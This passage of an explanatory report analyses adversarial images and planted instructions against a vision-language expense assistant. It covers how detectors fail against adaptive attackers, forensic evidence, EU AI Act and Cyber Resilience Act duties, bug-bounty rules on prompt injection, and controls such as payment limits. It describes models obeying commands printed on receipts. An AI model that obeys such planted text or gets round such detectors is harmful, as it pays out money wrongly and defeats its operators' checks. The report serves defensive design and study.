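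Newer detectors have the same problem to varying degrees. The AUC of the nearest-neighbor score in *GeoDetect* fell to between 50% and 74% when the attacker took the score into account. Another score from the same study measures how densely the surrounding vectors are packed at different distances. It did better on one set of images, but its AUC fell as low as 32% on the other.

Kalita and Singh's results are more encouraging because evading their stability check made the attack less effective. With changes of up to 4 levels, an ordinary attack succeeded 98% of the time. When the attacker gave some weight to stability, the success rate fell to 70% and the detector's AUC fell from 81% to 67%. With much more weight on stability, attacked images looked more stable than clean ones, but only 6% of attacks succeeded. Kalita and Singh tried only one way of balancing the two goals, and a better one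 might avoid much of this drop in success.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason for skepticism. It calls a detector robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if the detector accepts and correctly classifies $x$, and either rejects or correctly classifies every image within that distance. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ and needs no reject option.

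The classifier receives an altered image $\hat x$ that is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the classifier uses its answer. If not, the classifier searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for an image $x'$ that the detector accepts, and uses the answer for that image. Such an image must exist, because $x$ itself is close enough. Any $x'$ that the search finds satisfies

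$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon.$$

The detector is robust at this distance and has accepted $x'$, so its answer for $x'$ is correct.

Searching all those images is computationally intractable for a neural network, so the proof doesn't provide a practical classifier. It also doesn't show that robust detectors are impossible. Tramèr uses it to check whether published results are plausible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of 8 levels would imply an equally accurate classifier against changes of 4 levels, but the best known classifier reached about 79%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. He argues that unlimited computing time probably doesn't explain the difference, since the evidence suggests that a shortage of training data limits robust classifiers.

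The theorem concerns changes of limited size, so it has little bearing on a command printed in plain letters.

### Ten attacks in a million images

Even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a company receives a million images, 10 of which are attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and falsely flags 1% of other images will catch 9.5 attacks on average and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be real.

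In general, if a share $\pi$ of images are attacks, and the detector flags a share $r$ of attacks and a share $f$ of other images, then

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the detector could falsely flag only about one image in 105,000.

*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) reports a detector for CLIP that comes much closer to this. It caught 99.97% of successful attacks of one type and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. With 10 such attacks in a million images, it would catch nearly all of them and raise about 270 false alarms. About one alarm in 28 would be real, and a person could review all 280 flagged images. But the false-alarm rate was measured on normal test images, and it could be higher on blurred or heavily compressed receipts.

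An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by $r/f$, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For the detector with 95% detection and 1% false alarms, the odds rise by a factor of 95, from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,050. If the operator also had a clue that was independent of the alarm and 100 times as common in attacks as in other uploads, the probability of an attack would rise to about 9%. A second detector that also reacts to compression would add much less, because both would tend to flag the same harmless photos.

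### Evidence outside the pixels

Carlini and Wagner define a natural image as one that somebody "benignly created". An image's history determines whether it meets that definition, so an operator who wants to know about intent needs evidence beyond the pixels.

A file's origin can show whether anyone changed it. If the expense app takes the photo itself, it can immediately compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if the file does. A matching hash later rules out editing after that point, which makes the altered-image case much less likely. It doesn't rule out a pen stroke or a command on the paper, or a claimant who chose the photo because of its glare. A mismatch shows that the file changed, but the employee may only have cropped it. Missing camera information is even weaker evidence, because some apps remove it automatically.

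The original upload lets the operator repeat the failure. The operator should keep the file as it arrived, because the smaller copy that reaches the model may have lost the evidence or may contain text that is hard to see at full size. If the employee still has the unedited photo, the operator can work out exactly what changed. Suppose the model reads the unedited photo as 18.00 and the upload as 78.00. The operator can apply 1,000 random changes of the same size to the unedited photo, along with ordinary edits such as compression and brightening. If none of the random changes produces 78.00, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such changes would. If the ordinary edits don't produce it either, that is good evidence that somebody crafted the change, though it doesn't show who did it or whether it was part of an authorized test.

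Repeated near-copies of an image can be a sign that someone is searching for a version that fools the model. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed monitoring the sequence of images from each account and closing the account once an attack appears to be in progress. Their method can't detect attacks prepared entirely offline, such as images made on open models to fool a commercial one. *Blacklight* (2020) adds that a persistent attacker can use several accounts. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives stills from a security camera as an example of innocent near-copies.

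For receipts, the order of the results is more informative than the number of images submitted. An employee whose first photo is too dark will send another and stop when the model reads it correctly. Someone who gets a correct reading of 18.00, sends five slightly different versions and stops at 78.00 was probably looking for the error. Even then, the employee might have believed that 78.00 was the right total, so the operator should check the paper receipt and ask the employee about it.

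Similar failures across accounts point to a common cause, but not necessarily an attack. If claims from many employees fail on receipts from one café, the till may be printing a watermark that the model misreads as an instruction. If failures begin on the day of a model update and affect many cafés, the update is the more likely cause. A command on the receipts that is clearly addressed to expense software would be strong evidence of an attack, because a café has no ordinary reason to print one.

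Who gained from a failure suggests a motive, but one overpayment proves very little, since the honest employee in the glare case also gained 60.00. A pattern of misreadings is more informative. If misreadings were equally likely to favor the company or the claimant, the chance that ten in a row would favor the claimant would be $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.1%. But if 10,000 honest employees had ten misreadings each, about ten of them would show that pattern by chance. Real misreadings may also favor one side more often. An attacker who wants to disrupt the service rather than make money may gain nothing that appears in the company's records.

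### When the cause stays unknown

Often the operator will know that the model returned 78.00 for a receipt of 18.00 but never find out why. The operator should then record the cause as undetermined. They should also record separately what they know about intent, permission, and whether anyone crafted or selected the image, because one answer may be clear when the others aren't.

The record should also include whatever a later investigator would need to repeat the failure: the original file and its hash, the resized copy, the full prompt, the model version and settings, and the output. It should give the detector's score with its threshold and its false-alarm rate on similar photos, because "flagged as adversarial" on its own will look like a finding of guilt. It should also list the explanations the operator tested and the results. With this record, the operator can reopen the case if another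 employee uploads the same pattern six months later.

Counting undetermined cases as accidents would make attacks look rarer than they may be. Suppose an operator reviews 200 overpayments and finds 150 accidents, 10 attacks and 40 cases with no clear cause. Counting the 40 as accidents would put the share of attacks at 5%, but the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 25%, assuming the operator classified the other 160 correctly.

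## How laws, standards and bug reporting programmes treat the two

An operator may have legal duties after the assistant reads 18.00 as 78.00, even if the operator never finds out why it did. The European Union's AI Act, for example, contains some rules that apply only if somebody attacked the system and others that depend on how much harm the failure did.

### Two duties in one article

The AI Act places its main technical requirements on high-risk AI systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and systems that pose a significant risk to people's health, safety or rights in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. An expense assistant that only reads totals and pays claims is probably not high-risk, but it might be if the employer also used it to judge employees' conduct. The receipt cases are still a useful test of the rules, because a model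 that reads hospital scans can fail in the same ways.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 requires them to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate.

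Nolte and colleagues read the EU AI Act as separating robustness from cybersecurity by intent, so that robustness concerns unintentional causes, such as glare, and cybersecurity concerns deliberate ones, such as a planted instruction. EU ethics guidelines from 2019, on which the Act builds, still counted resistance to attack as part of robustness. The Commission first moved it to cybersecurity in its draft of the Act.

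The division conflicts with an older law, the EU Cybersecurity Act, which defines a cyber threat as any circumstance, event or action that could harm information systems, their users or other people. Nolte and colleagues point out that this definition includes unintentional causes. Glare on a receipt could arguably be a cyber threat under that law, but it is a robustness problem under the AI Act. A provider can still use a Cybersecurity Act certificate to show that a system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. Buyers should therefore check whether the tests behind such a certificate involved attackers, accidents or both.

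Nolte and colleagues also note that paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", while paragraph 5 requires only that they be "resilient". They infer that the duty concerning accidents is stricter, perhaps because providers have more control over errors and faults than over attackers. This explanation fits a software bug or a badly chosen image size better than it fits glare, since the provider doesn't control the lighting. The practical difference may also be small, because both duties take the state of the art into account and the Act allows providers to balance requirements against each other and accept some remaining risk.

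The wording could still matter when protection against attacks causes more accidental errors. Hardening LLaVA's encoder with FARE, for example, helped the model read words in attacked pictures but made it less accurate on clean ones. If paragraph 4 is the stricter duty, a provider would need good evidence that attacks are likely or very harmful to justify that loss of accuracy.

Providers must declare their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but Article 15 doesn't prescribe the metrics. Nolte and colleagues warn that the choice of metric affects how robust a system appears. Researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy from ordinary inputs to altered ones. By that measure, a model that falls from 60% to 58% is more robust than one that falls from 95% to 90%, even though the second is right far more often on both kinds of input.

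Paragraph 5 requires special measures for AI-specific vulnerabilities but doesn't define these vulnerabilities. Nolte and colleagues suggest imagining the AI model replaced by a program with rules written by people. If the vulnerability would disappear, they count it as specific to AI. By this test, the planted instruction exploits an AI-specific vulnerability, because a program that only matches the shapes of digits can't process a sentence as an instruction. A neat pen stroke that turns a 1 into a 7 does not, because that program would misread the digit too. The provider would still have to consider the pen stroke under the paragraph's general duty, but not necessarily under its list of AI-specific measures.

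That list ends with "model flaws", a term with no established meaning in machine learning. If it meant coding mistakes, the paragraph about attacks would also cover accidental faults. Nolte and colleagues argue that it should mean flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, supports their reading, since CEN-CENELEC lists "exploitation of model flaws" among the threats.

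The Act treats accidents and attacks even more differently for companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. If a model poses systemic risk, Article 55 requires its developer to protect it against attacks and run adversarial tests on it. Nolte and colleagues found no matching duty to make the model robust to accidental errors. A developer may therefore have to test whether its model resists jailbreaks, but Article 55 does not require it to measure how often the model misreads blurred receipts. A company that builds a high-risk system on that model would itself have to deal with those errors.

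### Attackers with a valid login

The dishonest claimant fits paragraph 5 badly. The employer gave the claimant a login and asked for receipts, so the claimant is not obviously unauthorised or a third party. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness because they misuse the system, but they don't settle whether someone with valid access can be an "unauthorised third party".

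If "unauthorised" describes the person, paragraph 5 covers a stranger who plants an instruction but not an employee who alters a receipt. If it describes the action, paragraph 5 can cover both, because the employer allowed the employee to submit receipts but not to manipulate the result. The second reading fits its purpose better, since an altered image does the same damage whoever uploads it.

Two other texts support this reading. A recital on general-purpose models lists the circumvention of safety measures as a threat, and a model's own users can circumvent them. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard also counts as an attack direct prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the system instructions as part of the input during an interaction. However, the recital explains the Act's purpose but isn't strictly binding, and it concerns a different article. The standard is only a draft, and it cannot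 determine what the law means.

Even under the narrow reading, Article 15 would still apply to an altered receipt. Paragraph 4 covers errors that arise from a system's interaction with people, and the wrong total is arguably such an error. But if Nolte and colleagues are right that paragraph 4 is stricter, the provider would owe more protection against a dishonest employee than against a malicious stranger. That odd result is another reason to prefer the wider reading.

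### Later dates and unfinished standards

Article 15 does not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

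If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the requirements generally apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Replacing the VLM inside a system may or may not count as a significant change, but it can change the system's resistance to attack, as the different results of M-Attack on successive GPT and Claude models suggest.

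For AI in certain regulated products, the Commission may also limit how Article 15 applies where other EU law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. AI requirements for machinery will fall under the EU's Machinery Regulation instead, so a factory robot that misreads a label will be subject to different rules from a medical device that misreads a scan.

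The legislators attributed the delay partly to late technical standards. If a provider follows a harmonized standard, meaning one that the Commission has accepted for this purpose, its system is legally presumed to comply. According to Nolte and colleagues, the Commission had asked for standards on both robustness and cybersecurity by 30 April 2025. The draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, only went out for comment in May 2026.

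According to its table of contents, the CEN-CENELEC draft requires providers to identify vulnerabilities and threats, decide which risks are relevant, and choose measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. It sets out separate measures for adversarial attacks and model flaws, and another clause covers threats to generative models. The testing clause includes requirements on choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. It also covers red-team tests and the events in a system's life that should trigger new tests.

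The draft's free sample ends before those clauses, so it shows that acceptance criteria exist but not what they are. It doesn't give the number of attempts a tester must make or the share of attacks that can succeed before a system fails. These details could decide the result. When Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface, for example, attackers were far more likely to succeed within 200 attempts than in one.

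The introduction to the draft suggests that providers will have a lot of freedom. It says there will be objective criteria for judging measures, but also that no provider can eliminate every risk. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This is sensible, given how many published defenses have failed against stronger attacks, but it gives the people who assess the justification a lot of discretion. The draft also includes organizational measures, although Article 15 mentions these only for robustness.

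Accuracy and robustness began as a separate project, prEN 18229-2, which appears to have since split into one part for each. The cybersecurity draft cannot substitute for them because it supports only paragraph 5. A provider could follow that draft in full without testing its model on ordinary photos, such as a receipt under a ceiling lamp.

### Reporting harm and reporting exploited weaknesses

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, even if no attack was involved. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

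The text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* requires a provider to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused, or probably caused, the incident, and in any event within 15 days of learning of the incident. Deadlines can be as short as two days, depending on the severity and type of incident, according to Jones Walker (2025), a law firm. The duty to report depends on whether the system caused the harm, so a provider can't wait until it knows whether an attacker was involved.

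One purpose of these reports, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), is to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the draft guidance counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents or malfunctions. A system malfunctions if it doesn't perform as intended or doesn't reach the performance levels in the provider's technical documentation.

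Suppose a hospital's AI system misses one tumor because the scan is blurred and another because someone planted an instruction in the image. If both patients suffer serious harm, the provider has to report both cases. The provider might argue that the first was not a malfunction because its documentation states that the system misses 20% of tumors. That argument would probably fail, because the draft guidance lists misclassification as a separate example and doesn't strictly distinguish incidents from malfunctions.

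The start date of this duty is less clear. When the European Commission published the draft, it expected the duty to apply from August 2026. The July amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which do not include Article 73, so on a literal reading the duty already applies. But the postponed sections contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty may have little to apply to before December 2027. The Commission's timeline supports this, since it does not list incident reporting among the rules that authorities began to enforce in August 2026.

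Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products, requires manufacturers to report a vulnerability in their product once they learn that somebody is actively exploiting it. The Act considers a vulnerability actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. They must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most other requirements from 11 December 2027.

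The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act can therefore require reports about different failures. An accidental misreading that seriously injures someone may be a serious incident under the AI Act, but it is not an exploited vulnerability. A crafted receipt that costs an employer 60.00 could be evidence of an exploited vulnerability if the Cyber Resilience Act covers the expense app, but it is not a serious incident. When the cause of an overpayment is never determined, there will rarely be "reliable evidence" of malice, so the app's manufacturer may never have to report it as an exploited vulnerability.

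### What companies pay researchers to report

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for reporting weaknesses. The bounty rules at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI show how these companies separate security problems from ordinary errors. Each program covers only the company's own products, so a researcher who fooled another company's expense assistant would normally report it to that company.

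Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* describes two ways to manipulate a model's answers. Command injection makes the model depart from its intended behavior. The command can be a specially crafted image, but inserting irrelevant text does not count as command injection. Input perturbation changes a valid input so that the model gives a wrong output. To qualify, the change must work consistently and have a demonstrable effect on security.

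Microsoft explicitly distinguishes input perturbation from simply finding wrong outputs. An unaltered photo like those in ImageNet-A would therefore not count as input perturbation. It would also not count if a claimant took fifty ordinary photos of a receipt and submitted the one that the model misread in the claimant's favor. The claimant would be attacking the system as deliberately as a forger, but would not have changed a valid input.

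Microsoft treats a manipulation as more severe if it affects users other than the attacker, and excludes cases in which only the attacker sees the manipulated answer. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* applies the same principle to prompt injection. The programme also excludes hallucinations in which the model responds as if it had run code, and directs reports about harmful content to a category called "AI derived harm". The highest standard award for manipulating a model's answers is $8,000, compared with $30,000 for conventional code injection.

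Google's (2023) bug reporting rules for its generative products put hallucinations and jailbreaks in a user's own session in the same out-of-scope category. Hallucinations can be accidental and jailbreaks are always deliberate, but neither necessarily harms another person. Prompt injection was in scope if it secretly changed a victim's account or influenced decisions that directly affected victims. Adversarial perturbations were in scope only if an attacker could use them to reliably fool a security control.

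*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Most affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to judge. Only the first person to report a bug gets paid, and it is difficult to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same bug. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox acknowledge that jailbreaks do real harm, so the exclusion doesn't mean Google considers them unimportant.

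Google replaced these rules in 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the new rules exclude prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, but cover attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information without approval. However, TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* mentions prompt injection among the vulnerabilities covered. The two accounts could both be correct if Google pays for reports of an injection's effects on a victim, but not for reports of the injection alone. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, direct reports of content problems to each product's feedback function, which records details such as the model version.

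OpenAI (2026) launched a separate bounty program for safety problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. It covers third-party prompt injection when an attacker's text makes a victim's agent leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. General jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI runs private campaigns for certain kinds, such as those involving biological risks.

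OpenAI also accepts reports of other potentially harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material. This rule does not mention an attacker, so it could cover an accident like the one Jones and colleagues observed, in which an agent asked to create a limited account opened the whole machine to password logins. The announcement does not mention hallucinations.

| Failure | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
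|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented answer | No bounty without an effect on security | Product feedback | No specific rule, but harmful agent actions are in scope |
| Jailbreak that affects only the user | No bounty | Product feedback | Out of scope, apart from private campaigns |
| Planted instruction that harms someone else | In scope | In scope if it changes the victim's account or data, or leaks sensitive information | In scope if it works at least half the time |

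All three companies give more weight to who is harmed and how than to whether someone caused the failure deliberately. Cause still plays some part, because a researcher usually has to show how an attacker could produce the failure, but the researcher can report it before anyone has attacked a real user.

The reproducibility rules favor attacks that work often. If a planted instruction hijacks an agent in 10% of cases, an attacker who reaches 1,000 victims would hijack about 100 agents, but the attack would fall far short of OpenAI's 50% threshold. A few trials also can't establish whether an attack meets the threshold. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten trials, and one with a true rate of 60% has about a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times.

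Companies have practical reasons for requiring reproducible reports. Brown and Jaycox explain that when staff can't repeat a failure, they can't tell whether the report is wrong, they have made a mistake themselves, or the failure happens only once in a hundred tries. They would need about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure. Changes to the model in the meantime can also make a failure disappear and later return.

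### The receipt cases under each set of rules

The table applies these rules to the three original receipts and the café's watermark. It assumes that the expense assistant is a high-risk system, that the Cyber Resilience Act covers it, and that its maker runs a bug bounty with rules like those above.

| Case | Article 15 | Serious incident under the AI Act | Exploited vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act | Bug bounty |
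|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | Paragraph 4 | No | No | No |
| Image altered by the claimant | Paragraph 5, or paragraph 4 on the narrow reading | No | Probably, if the evidence is reliable | Probably under Microsoft's rules, if the change works consistently |
| Planted instruction | Paragraph 5 | No | Probably, if the evidence is reliable | Yes, if it reliably harms someone other than the attacker |
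| Café watermark | Paragraph 4 | No | No | Yes, if a researcher shows that an attacker could do the same |

The altered image is harder to classify under OpenAI's rules. The section on prompt injection refers to attacker text, which presumably includes words in a photograph but not scattered pixel changes. A researcher could instead report the attack under the rule on other harmful agent actions, but would then have to show that the possible loss was material. Under Google's 2023 rules, the outcome would have depended on whether an expense check counted as a security control.

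The watermark example shows why a bug bounty can treat an accident as a security problem. The café wasn't attacking anyone, but the assistant followed the words "VOID, DO NOT PROCESS", which suggests that it might also follow a command to approve a payment. A researcher who demonstrates this has found a vulnerability, even though an accident revealed it. If an attacker later uses the vulnerability to steal money, the assistant's maker may have to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act.

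None of the four cases is a serious incident under the AI Act, because an error of 60.00 is not serious harm. But a hospital might use a similar high-risk system to read insulin doses from photographed prescriptions. If the system read 18 units as 78 and the patient suffered serious harm, the provider would have to report the incident, whether the cause was glare, a forged digit or a planted instruction.

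## Setting requirements for a system that faces both

Article 15 of the AI Act requires appropriate accuracy and resistance to attack but gives no numbers. The operator of an expense assistant has to choose them, and needs separate requirements for accidental errors and attacks. Car makers already work with a similar pair of requirements.

### The division used for road vehicles

The standard for accidents is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken and nobody is attacking the system. For example, an emergency braking system may work exactly as designed and still miss a pedestrian at dusk because its camera performs poorly in low light. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but it excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's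 intended use.

Its counterpart is ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which covers cybersecurity from a vehicle's design to its decommissioning. It includes methods for analyzing threats and defines an attack's feasibility as how easily its steps can be carried out. It sets out a process for managing risk but doesn't prescribe any particular technology.

ISO 21448 requires numerical acceptance criteria for each safety goal, according to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022). The standard's process sorts situations into known or unknown and safe or unsafe, according to *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022). Developers look for unknown hazards and then make the known ones safe. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the standard to a pedestrian detector and leaves out attacks because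 the standard does, so its safety argument does not cover deliberate attempts to fool the camera.

The pairing fits VLMs badly in several ways. A braking system performs one task, but a general VLM accepts any picture and any question, so nobody can list its operating conditions or estimate how many unknown hazards remain. The expense assistant's operating conditions are easier to list because the operator can restrict it to receipts.

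Using two standards can also split responsibility for one weakness between two teams. If the assistant obeys text on receipts, the café's watermark falls under ISO 21448 and a planted command under ISO/SAE 21434. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) applies the ISO 21448 process to sensor attacks, since a compromised sensor limits a vehicle's performance much as a poor one does. An operator could similarly avoid the split by keeping one list of weaknesses for both teams.

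ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, such as an employee brightening a photo, but excludes feature abuse, such as a claimant altering one. The operator therefore has to name the claimant as an attacker in the security requirement.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO 21448 for being vague about how to turn a risk limit for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components. Setting such targets is even harder for a VLM that another company supplies and may update. The operator should set limits on wrong payments, which it can measure itself, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

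### A reliability requirement

For an assistant that pays for meals, the requirement might read:

> The assistant pays the wrong amount on fewer than 0.1% of claims when an employee photographs a printed meal receipt with the expense app and the digits of the total are at least 15 pixels tall in the copy the model receives. Each quarter, an auditor draws 3,000 such claims at random from all offices and compares the payments with the paper receipts. The assistant fails if any payment is wrong. If a photo does not meet the conditions, the app asks for another, and after two attempts a person reads the receipt. People must not have to read more than 5% of receipts.

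An error-free sample of 3,000 is just large enough to support the 0.1% limit with 95% confidence. But a system with a true error rate of 0.01% would still fail this test about one time in four, so the developer has to aim for an error rate well below the limit or use a larger sample.

Without the 5% limit in the last sentence, the operator could reach almost any error rate by sending every difficult photo to a person.

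The auditor also needs a separate set of photos that are blurred, dim or obscured by reflections to check that the app asks for a new photo, because a random sample of claims may contain too few of them. If the app cannot recognize that a reflection covers a digit, it will pay claims that should have gone to a person.

### A security requirement

The second requirement starts with the people who might attack:

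> One attacker is an employee with a valid account who can edit the image file and knows how the assistant's defenses work, but sees only whether the company pays. Another has no account but can print any text on a receipt. The system must allow no more than two overpayments to a red team that has both attackers' abilities, 40 hours of work and 200 submissions. Even if an attacker completely controls the model's output, no account may receive more than 600 euros before a person checks one of its claims, and nobody may change the payment rules or see another employee's data.

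No test can show that an attack doesn't exist, so the limits on time and submissions set a point at which to stop. The test allows two overpayments because some may be accidents. At an error rate of 0.1%, 200 ordinary submissions would produce more than two misreadings in only about one test in a thousand.

The operator can test the last sentence without any skill in attacking models. An engineer replaces the model with a small program that returns whatever an attacker would want, such as 978.00 for every receipt, and checks that payments stop at 600 euros. The result stays valid even if someone finds a better attack on the model, but a change to the payment software can invalidate it.

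Neither requirement covers fake receipts, a common fraud. AI has become the leading way to fake receipts for expense claims, as Gaetano (2026) reports in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*. If a claimant invents a receipt for 78.00, a model that outputs 78.00 has read it correctly. The operator needs another requirement for checking that the purchase happened.

### What the two failures cost

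Suppose that employees submit 100,000 claims a year. The assistant misreads 0.1% of them, and each misreading costs the company 20 euros on average. The yearly loss is

$$100{,}000\times 0.001\times 20=2{,}000\text{ euros}.$$

Now suppose a claimant finds one altered image that works and uses it 500 times, gaining 60 euros each time. The loss is 30,000 euros. The attack produces five times as many wrong payments as the accidents and costs fifteen times as much.

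If each account may make only 10 claims without review, the claimant's gain falls to 600 euros, assuming a gain of 60 euros per claim. A claimant who could make the model read 18.00 as 978.00 would gain 9,600 euros from ten claims, so the security requirement also limits the amount.

The effect on honest employees depends on how often the count restarts. Suppose 1,900 employees file 40 claims a year each and 100 frequent travelers file 240. If the limit of 10 covers the whole year, people have to review 80,000 claims. At 50 cents of staff time per review, that costs 40,000 euros, which is more than the attack would cost. If the count restarts every month, most employees never reach the limit and only 12,000 of the travelers' claims need review, which costs 6,000 euros. But the attacker can then take 600 euros every month.

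A better rule is to stop after every ten claims until a person has checked one of them, chosen at random. This takes 10,000 reviews a year and costs 5,000 euros. Suppose the reviewer always recognizes an altered receipt and closes the account. An attacker who alters all ten claims then gains 600 euros before the account is closed. An attacker who alters one claim in every ten gains only 60 euros per round but lasts ten rounds on average, so the expected total is the same and spreading out the fraud doesn't help. If there is at most one such attack a year, the reviews save money when its probability is above about 17%.

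An attacker with 50 accounts can still take 30,000 euros. An employer usually creates one account per employee, so the attacker would need many conspirators or stolen passwords. A shopping app that pays cashback on uploaded receipts is more exposed. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of prices for fake account verifications on more than 500 sites. Some verifications cost as little as 8 cents, according to *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* (Min, 2025). Such an app also needs limits on payments to each bank account and on total payments per day.

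Account limits are even less effective against a planted instruction. If a café's till prints a command on its receipts and 500 honest employees each submit one, the company can lose 30,000 euros without any account reaching its limit. The operator could add a limit for each café, or pause payments when several receipts from one place produce unusual amounts.

### Which controls address which failure

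| Control | Glare | Image altered by the claimant | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photo | Usually fixes the error | Claimant alters the new photo too | Command is still on the receipt |
| Abstaining when a reading is doubtful | Helps if the software recognizes the doubt | Attacker can aim for a confident reading | Little help, since the text may be perfectly clear |
| Second model | Some help | Some help if the attack doesn't fool both | Little help if both obey the command |
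| Keeping receipt text out of the approval decision | No effect | No effect | Blocks commands to approve a claim |
| Restricted permissions | Limit what a wrong reading can affect | Limit what the attacker can reach | Limit what the attacker can reach |
| Limit on unreviewed payments | Little effect on small errors | Limits the loss per account | Needs a limit per café as well |
| Confirmation by a person other than the claimant | Helps | Helps if the change is visible or the person sees 18.00 | Helps |
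| Delay that lets the company cancel a payment | Helps if someone notices in time | Helps if someone notices in time | Helps if someone notices in time |

Asking the claimant to confirm the total takes less effort than asking a colleague. An honest employee will usually correct 78.00 to 18.00, whether glare or a planted command caused the error, but a dishonest one will confirm 78.00. A colleague who looks at the photo will easily catch an error caused by scattered pixel changes, because a person still reads 18.00, but may accept a total altered with a neat pen stroke.

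Abstention works best if the software can predict an error before the model answers. Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from an image and a question whether a larger model would fail (*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, 2026). For Claude 4.5 Haiku, it caught 76% of the errors, and 41% of its warnings were correct. An operator might accept that many false warnings if each one only causes a retake. But the classifier learned from ordinary photos and questions, so this result isn't evidence that it would recognize an attack.

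### Why a second copy is a weak check

Suppose that the assistant pays only when two models return the same total. If each is wrong on 0.1% of receipts and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only one receipt in a million. The general formula, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, is

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

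Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. Two identical copies that always pick the most likely token make the same errors, so $\rho=1$ and both are still wrong on 0.1% of receipts. Even at $\rho=0.5$, two models with that error rate are both wrong on about 0.05% of receipts, or 500 times as often as independent models would be.

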